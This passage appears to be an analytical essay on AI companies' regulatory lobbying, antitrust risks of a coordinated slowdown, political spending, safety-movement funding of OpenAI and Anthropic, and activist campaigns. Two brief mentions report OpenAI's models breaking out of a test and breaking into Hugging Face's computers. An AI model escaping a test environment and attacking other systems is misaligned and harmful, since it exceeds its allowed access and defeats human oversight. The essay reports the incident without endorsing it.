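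Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, recounts a post on X in which Amodei discussed regulatory capture. Amodei thought that libertarians in Silicon Valley saw all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere saw it as a check on corporate power. He considered both views too simple, because everything "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but he did not expect only one or a few companies to survive.

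Sacks answered that a "DMV for AI" would make models wait for approval, as American drivers wait for licences at the DMV, and would handicap the United States against China. Kahn disagreed, pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, Kahn argued, but diners are better off with food safety laws.

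Kahn's comparison with restaurants rebuts the claim that regulation always kills competition, but it is less reassuring about AI. A modest loan is enough to open a restaurant but not a frontier AI company, and losing one firm to a badly written rule hurts competition more when there are only a handful. Sacks also has a point about queues. An agency with too few testers could delay everyone, and the delay would hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty.

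### Open models

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and in July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting their use. Part of the argument was about distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which lets a company copy many of a competitor's abilities at much lower cost. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" and its statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

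Sacks thought a crackdown could have much the same effect as a ban. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that American companies would stop building on Chinese models if people regarded those models as stolen goods. Two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Sacks said calling such models tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

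Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everybody in AI, organised an open letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google were missing at first but signed within days. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, was the only major developer that did not sign. The two companies did agree in opposing blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In Masnick's view, Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted to ban everything that made them good.

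Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who became one of its critics, goes further, claiming that the aim is to ban open competitors. Anthropic's written proposals include no such ban. Under the June framework, a developer with modest revenue and research spending would be exempt even if it published a powerful model. Amodei has also said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

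However, the framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, make a covered developer restrict access to a model already in use. A large company that had published the model's weights could not comply. Nvidia or another company of its size would therefore take a legal risk each time it published the weights of a very capable model, while Anthropic could comply by switching its model off.

This tells us little about Anthropic's motives. If some models really are dangerous, they are worse when their developer can't withdraw them, so a company sincerely concerned about safety would ask for the same rule as one trying to block competitors. Anthropic's position on distillation is equally ambiguous. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but a company would want to stop rivals from copying its product even if the copies kept them.

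Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. Such controls would also hold back the companies that publish the strongest open alternatives to his products. The measures aimed at China probably do more to weaken actual competitors than anything else Anthropic asks for.

### Permission to slow down

The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 began with embedded evaluators. Its second step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

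Such an agreement could be profitable. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model, which then earns $300 million a month until a rival releases a better one. If that takes eight months, the company makes a profit of $400 million. If all the companies slow down and the model lasts a year, the profit is $1.6 billion, four times as much, without the company having improved anything. A slowdown also benefits whichever company is ahead, and Karpf points out that when Amodei wrote the essay, his company was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public.

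Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they ordinarily treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. A company that pauses alone takes little legal risk, but it achieves little if the others carry on. A formal agreement between companies is the riskiest option. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests every company's models and tells companies when to pause, would fall in between.

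The measures that make a pause trustworthy, such as firm promises, outside checks and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition among engineers would endanger the public, treating it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

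The lawsuit came within a week of the essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on behalf of all American subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case relies heavily on the chief executives' public statements on September 12. Agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of a contract, but the suit shows why company lawyers would want an exemption before anyone signed anything.

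Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had already given his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would protect them from newcomers. By October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and Trump administration officials were calling the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of corporate power, who rarely side with the administration, agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

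Some antitrust exemptions would be much narrower. A law can let companies warn each other about risks without letting them agree on prices. In July U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which concerns how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) published an endorsement from Google. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

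Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of danger, the companies would be obeying the law instead of conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption. A company that mainly wanted safety should like this at least as much as a private agreement, but a would-be cartel should like it less, because its members could no longer set the terms or drop them once they became unprofitable.

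By this test, the companies look somewhat better than Ferguson suggests. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government in July to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Altman wanted the government to make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei's position in his September essay was a little less clear, because he said the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and only enabling them would let the companies decide the terms.

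*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. This would hold back the company with the best model the most and a start-up with no frontier model not at all, which is roughly the reverse of a barrier to entry.

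Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic wait only 14 days in the meantime (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, but one morning's trading is not enough to show whether they expected it to hurt anyone else.

### What the companies lobbied for

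Bills are a better test than essays, because a company has to say which rules it would accept. Three state bills have mattered most.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and anyone who spends more than $10 million on substantially retraining one | Everyone else |
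| SB 53, California (signed in 2025) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Smaller frontier developers need not publish a full safety framework, but must still report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed in 2025) | Large frontier developers, under a revenue threshold of $500 million a year | Smaller developers |

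SB 1047, the most demanding, would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue developers that neglected these duties. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and it also protects whistleblowers. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold based on spending, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

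Supporters of deregulation wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In 2025 they tried to use a budget bill to freeze such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (The Daily Signal). That December, Sacks led another attempt through the defence bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That attempt also failed (MacKenzie, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*).

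Here is where five companies stood:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it, later said it could "live with it" | Welcomed it when the governor signed | For |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | For |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse it, but called it a step towards balanced regulation | An industry group it co-founded campaigned against it | For |
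| Anthropic | Asked for changes, got many of them, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, later supported it | Against the ten-year freeze; would accept a narrow override by a strong federal law |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it | Opposed | For |

Most of this table shows plain opposition to regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded to comply with SB 1047, and its thresholds would have spared nearly every start-up. If they wanted strict rules as a barrier, they passed up a good chance to get them. The federal override proposed in 2025 was a freeze on state laws, with no comparable federal standard to replace them. The companies' support for override can still look like support for regulation, because they usually ask for a single national standard.

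Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to the RAISE Act is harder to explain. The firm says regulation threatens "little tech", but the act leaves out almost all the small companies it says it speaks for. The firm may fear that the thresholds will fall over time, or object on principle to rules about how people develop AI. It has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests are not only those of small companies.

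Anthropic is the one company in the table whose record could fit regulatory capture, but the details give Sacks's charge little support. The company asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, whereas a company trying to keep out competitors should have wanted the strict version. Amodei says he had mixed feelings because the rules might have missed the real risks. Clark worried in 2025 that fines under the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies, although the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to them. When Congress considered the freeze on state laws, Amodei asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

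This record is also consistent with commercial self-interest. Anthropic already published safety policies and test results before SB 53 required them, so the law added few new obligations for Anthropic while requiring its competitors to do the same. A company can sincerely want everyone to follow its own good practice and also welcome the burden this places on its rivals.

By the summer of 2026, the companies' positions on safety rules had moved closer together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing. It describes Amodei, Altman and Hassabis as broadly in agreement, while the administration publicly resisted a formal regulator but improvised restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who already suspected a cartel could point to this agreement, but it also followed a series of alarming events,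 including the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman calling that incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders also put large sums into political campaigns, which is harder to dismiss as talk. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it reported raising about $125 million in 2025. It wanted a national AI policy in place of state laws, and its first declared target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own groups, which concentrated on state politics. On the other side, Anthropic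 announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

On these figures, the money against state regulation was more than nine times Anthropic's gift. If safety rules mainly served large AI companies, one would expect more of those companies' money to support the rules. Anthropic's $20 million is consistent with either an attempt at regulatory capture or concern about safety, since both motives could lead a company to fund politicians who support its proposals. But Brockman's donations are awkward for OpenAI, because its chief executive was asking the government to prepare for slowing AI down while Brockman, its president, funded a campaign against the sponsor of a disclosure law.

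The deregulators' spending did not produce a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the party's leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. The election is a crude measure of the spending's effect, because Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties and voters had many other concerns. President Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes.

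### Quieter kinds of influence

The 17 policy specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 described less visible methods of lobbying more often than fights over bills. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that officials need. Seven mentioned officials' respect for high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

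Amodei's essays are agenda-setting in the ordinary sense, since he wants federal safety law to focus on four catastrophic risks, which do not include discrimination or surveillance. But he discusses surveillance and job losses separately, and Anthropic's framework would let states legislate on everything it does not cover. A company trying to keep these subjects off the agenda would more likely have supported the freeze on state laws.

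In August 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen accused companies of warning about dangers after blocking the rules that might have dealt with them. This charge is better supported than Sacks's because it fits what most of the companies did. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047 in 2024, and two years later the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic played a smaller part, since it weakened the bill and then more or less supported it.

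The companies could reply that the evidence had changed. In 2024 no AI model had broken out of a test and attacked another company, so an honest person could have thought strict rules premature. But SB 1047 required safety plans, audits and a way to shut models down, which were useful precautions against the kind of incident that later changed Altman's mind. If Democrats bring a similar bill to a vote in 2027, the companies will no longer be able to call the danger hypothetical.

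## What activists and safety groups give companies, and what they cost them

Safety groups campaigned for the California bills that most of the big AI companies opposed, but the AI safety community also helped build some of those companies. Its donors gave money to OpenAI and invested in Anthropic, its career advisers pointed people towards jobs at both, and its writers gave the founders some of their reasons for building the technology. Companies also benefit from their associates' good reputations, though this is harder to measure.

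### A $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. The foundation got no shares, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

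In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and future policy problems. The foundation thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, which was a good forecast. It also hoped close ties with a leading developer would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk.

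Companies and safety groups can each give the other legitimacy. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, assumed that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant meant little to OpenAI as money and concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement as a safety organisation. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. In the same year, Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which was not trying to build powerful AI.

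Hoffman was probably wrong about the money. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly a quarter of that.

The effect of the board seat is harder to judge. While Karnofsky held the seat, from 2017 to 2021, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and began to sell access to GPT-3. The grant's defenders answer that outsiders can rarely trace one director's influence, and that OpenAI would have existed without the foundation. Both points are reasonable, but the first also makes it hard to show that the seat was worth having. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. Two years later she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days.

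The people involved were also close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. The disclosure warned readers about the conflict of interest but didn't remove it. The foundation considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us," and people are bad at judging that about their friends.

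### Anthropic's first investors

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic raised $124 million that year in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with roots in effective altruism.

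The second round was much bigger, at $580 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried led it. He was the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of effective altruism's largest donors. Anthropic named Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues among the other investors. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud.

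People from the safety movement led both of the rounds that raised this $704 million, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product. Not all of the money came from people worried about AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in the first round. Amazon and Google, which invested billions later, might have backed the same team from the start.

The investment has since made the movement partly dependent on the company. If most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from investors in Anthropic, as Gyges says, Anthropic's failure would shrink the budgets of many groups that might criticise it. METR's critics have already questioned its independence on these grounds.

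### Staff and ideas

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers, lists jobs at AI companies on its job board. It described the listed jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. They included safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also IT support, product engineering and writing prompts for customers. When a critic complained in 2023, the charity removed one engineering job and kept most of the rest. The listings are good evidence that the movement recommended these companies as employers, but they don't show how many people took the jobs or would have found them anyway.

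The movement's ideas may have mattered more than its recruits. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wants OpenAI shut down, and Altman may have enjoyed giving him the credit, but there is some support for the claim about DeepMind's funding. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Tallinn also invested.

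Safety researchers also gave companies a reason to build larger models quickly. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that researchers would have time to make them safe before a more reckless competitor caught up. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when students at leading universities considered ten a luxury. In 2020 Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improved predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. This was a useful scientific result, and it also showed every competitor that buying more computing power and data would improve its models.

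Hao doubts the usual defence, that someone else would soon have done what OpenAI's safety researchers did. In her account, Google did not commit itself fully until ChatGPT frightened its executives, and Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT. This suggests that the researchers brought the race forward, perhaps by years, but it is weaker evidence that the race would never have happened without them.

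### Should careful people work there?

Some members of the safety movement think safety work at AI companies does more harm than good. They say the researchers make products easier to sell, as training on human feedback did, while the companies use their presence to look responsible. Looking responsible may help a company avoid stricter rules and recruit engineers who would refuse to work for one they thought reckless. On this view, even excellent safety research can leave the world worse off, because the company uses it to develop AI faster.

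Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic's plan was essentially to be the good guys and have a seat at the table when AI became dangerous. He did not think such a plan was bound to fail, but it required an uncomfortable amount of trust in Anthropic's leaders, soon after the movement had trusted Bankman-Fried.

The reply is that the companies will build AI anyway, so it is better to have careful people working there. Engineers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with a colleague who worries about it. Only employees can see what a company is doing and blow the whistle. A researcher with little influence now may have more after an accident, when managers want her advice.

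How good this reply is depends on the job. Suppose a worried engineer turns down an offer and the company hires its next choice, who is 5% less productive. The refusal barely slows the company. But the replacement may also be much less worried, which could matter a great deal when a manager asks whether to delay a release. A careful person therefore has a good reason to take a job with a say in such decisions, and hardly any reason to take one in IT support. The calculation also changes if many people refuse at once, because the company may run out of candidates.

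Critics answer that cautious employees rarely act on their concerns when a decision matters, but there is more evidence against this now than there was in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the American government to prepare ways of slowing automated AI research. Outsiders could not have given the same warnings with the same authority. But Coxon had first spent three years helping to build the models, and much of the attention he received was for leaving. Someone who takes such a job in order to be a cautious influence should decide beforehand what would make her resign, preferably before she owns shares that give her a reason to stay.

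### What outside critics say about the movement

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem starts with the movement's beliefs. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) groups together seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same outlook motivates both the attempt to build AGI and the attempt to make it safe, and that companies use the language of safety to centralise power and escape accountability.

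The history is a poor guide to whether the warnings are true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, and correlation is still useful. The grouping also includes both people who want to build superhuman AI and people who want to ban it. Torres calls their quarrel a "narcissism of small differences", but a ban would matter a lot to an investor.

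Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test whether a bridge will carry its expected load because the bridge has a defined task. Nobody can list all the tasks of a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it in the same way. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for specific tasks instead. Some critics inside the safety movement make a similar argument, noting that safety engineers in other industries start by deciding who will use a machine and for what. Developers can still test a general model for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but passing shows only that the model lacks the dangers they thought to test for.

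*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety field grew and describes a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from a charity, win a prize from a foundation, and take a job at a company or a government office. At each step, the people judging her probably share the beliefs she started with.

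Most academic fields have something similar, and climate scientists also give one another prizes. The important question is whether people who disagree can get a hearing. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk. One of its two first prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other went to a critic of a well-known argument that AI will suddenly escape human control. So the community pays for some dissent. But the foundation chose the questions, and someone who thought the money should go to the problem of worker surveillance instead would have struggled to enter.

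In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (September 2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Matthew Petti objects to secrecy and the concentration of control over AI. He argues that fear of superintelligence leads people to want the technology in a few hands. He cites the scenarios in *AI 2027*, where even in the happy ending the American government forces the AI companies to consolidate under the president's control. If governments banned uncontrolled research, he says, the public would understand AI less well and lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses.

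Petti is right that worry about safety can become a reason for secrecy, and OpenAI is an early example. In December 2015 Scott Alexander published an essay questioning OpenAI's plan to share its work openly, since this might help someone careless build a dangerous AI. After the essay reached OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied in an email that the company should become less open over time and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. Open Philanthropy had similar doubts, and noted with approval in 2017 that OpenAI had moved closer to its view.

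However, companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep secrets, and much of the safety movement has campaigned to make them publish more about risks. Encode, which began as a youth movement, co-sponsored SB 53, California's disclosure law. The proposal to halt frontier development would not leave the technology with a monopoly either, since the leading companies would also have to stop. Petti's objection applies best to plans that would stop everyone except a few approved companies.

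### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

Companies can also gain credibility from groups that don't work on extinction risk. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a charity that advises parents about media and technology, co-sponsored a California bill to protect children from chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other companies opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. The charity then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had combined their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

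In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Critics usually have to infer that a company wants public trust from such a partnership, but here an executive said so to a reporter.

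OpenAI also set up a political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On April 1, the San Francisco Standard reported that several child-safety groups among its members had not realised OpenAI was behind it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI...* repeats the Standard's finding that OpenAI "entirely funded" the coalition, and says the company did not respond to a request for comment. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, calls the coalition a front group.

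Zukas (2026) gives the most detailed account in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From*, though he writes for a company that sells privacy software. By his account, three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on January 8. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. The coalition launched in March with 14 listed members. Its website's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI, and its new emails dropped the small-print disclosure. Two members resigned when they learned about OpenAI's role. Another member first heard of it from the Standard's reporter.

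All three accounts rely on the Standard's reporting, so they count as one source. The word "secretly" in some headlines is an overstatement, because OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which it filed with the state in January, lists the committee's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But small charities do not usually search campaign filings before answering an email about protecting children. At least three of the 14 members did not know who was paying, and the coalition could easily have told them.

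Gizmodo and Zukas suspect a further motive. The measure would have required companies to check users' ages, and Altman chairs a company, World, that sells a way to prove one's age. He should be open about that interest, but it is weak evidence of a plan, because OpenAI used a different company, Persona, when it introduced age checks in ChatGPT.

EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, joined child-safety and civil society groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because they thought its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, declined to join the coalition. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he dismissed a later set of OpenAI proposals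 as "half-measures".

The backers put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In an August 28 letter, OpenAI (2026) urged Newsom to sign a new bill, SB 1119, and presented it as building partly on its own work for the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on September 10. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

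OpenAI opposed one bill, paid for a milder alternative and eventually supported a law that could cost it money in court. This fits Ochigame's observation that companies resist strict rules and accept moderate ones. It also suggests that the groups that refused to join the coalition gained something by refusing, since one of their main complaints was about liability.

### A charity that took the money

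In January 2024, Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI on guidelines and teaching materials. The partnership did not stop it from rating ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025).

In May 2026 the charity launched a Youth AI Safety Institute to test products that children use. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, several financiers and the Walton family's foundation. Common Sense Media (2026) says the institute has complete editorial control and that employees of its funders may not sit on its advisory board.

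The rules were soon tested, and the charity's response shows that it was not selling its approval. OpenAI's August letter to Newsom had praised ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections for young users. Six weeks later the charity called the same product an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

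The money could still influence which questions the charity asks, as it can in universities. The charity's criticism may even make its endorsement more valuable to OpenAI, since parents have less reason to trust a group that approves of everything. But the partnership helped OpenAI most when the charity lent its name to the ballot measure, a political decision that rules about editorial independence don't cover. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced another $2 million in November for an international research network, and the researchers who receive it will also have to choose what to put their names to.

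### Police facial recognition

Activists have also persuaded companies to stop selling a product. After *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested facial analysis software from more companies. In January 2019 they reported that Amazon's misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women 31% of the time and never that of lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already spent $12.33 testing Amazon's software on photographs of members of Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots.

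Amazon disputed both tests. Among other objections, it said the ACLU had used the default setting instead of the stricter one Amazon recommended to police. Some Amazon employees and dozens of AI researchers asked the company to stop selling the software to police forces. In May 2019 its shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to do so.

A year later a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. On June 8, 2020, IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. On June 10, Amazon banned police from using its facial recognition software for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it.

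The timing suggests that the protests led the companies to act, since two years of research and petitions had not been enough. But the protests were about police violence in general. Researchers and campaigners had already identified a specific product for companies to stop selling, and had made it embarrassing to defend. This is some of the best evidence against the view that research on bias only helps companies sell better software.

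The companies gave up little. Facial recognition was a small business for IBM, Microsoft said it had not been selling the technology to American police, and police forces could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI. In 2023 IBM signed a contract to build a British government biometrics system that would include face matching, and said this was consistent with its promise. But Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, after the protests had died down.

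### Campaigns and subpoenas

Several safety groups now campaign directly against AI companies. MIRI has turned from research to arguing for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 because it thought the company had broken a promise to publish safety information. The Midas Project tracks companies' safety promises and quiet changes to them. Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them.

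OpenAI's late 2024 plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control brought many of its critics together. Encode filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block the plan in court. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, complained that the public could not tell whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission or chasing profits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general probably deserve more credit than the campaigners, because they could have taken OpenAI to court.

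That year OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofit critics in the litigation over its restructuring, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, among other things. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said OpenAI asked him for a record of every journalist and congressional office his group had talked to about the restructuring.

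OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Both groups said he did not fund them. OpenAI's question was fair in a lawsuit against Musk, particularly for a group that had filed a brief on his side, but asking for a list of journalists went well beyond it. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

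The subpoenas are strong evidence that OpenAI saw these particular groups as opponents, since companies do not usually subpoena people who are useful to them. But a company can fight one part of a movement while benefiting from its ties with another. On September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical website, says the timing looked like a "PR move".

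OpenAI may simply have appointed Christiano to meet a deadline, since an agreement with California's attorney general gave it about six more weeks to appoint a director who did not also sit on the company's board. He was also an odd choice if the company only wanted someone for show, because he said publicly that month that people might soon lose control of AI. But only two of the 11 directors, including him, are not on the company's board, so OpenAI gets credit for his presence with little risk that he will outvote the others.

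### Refusing the words

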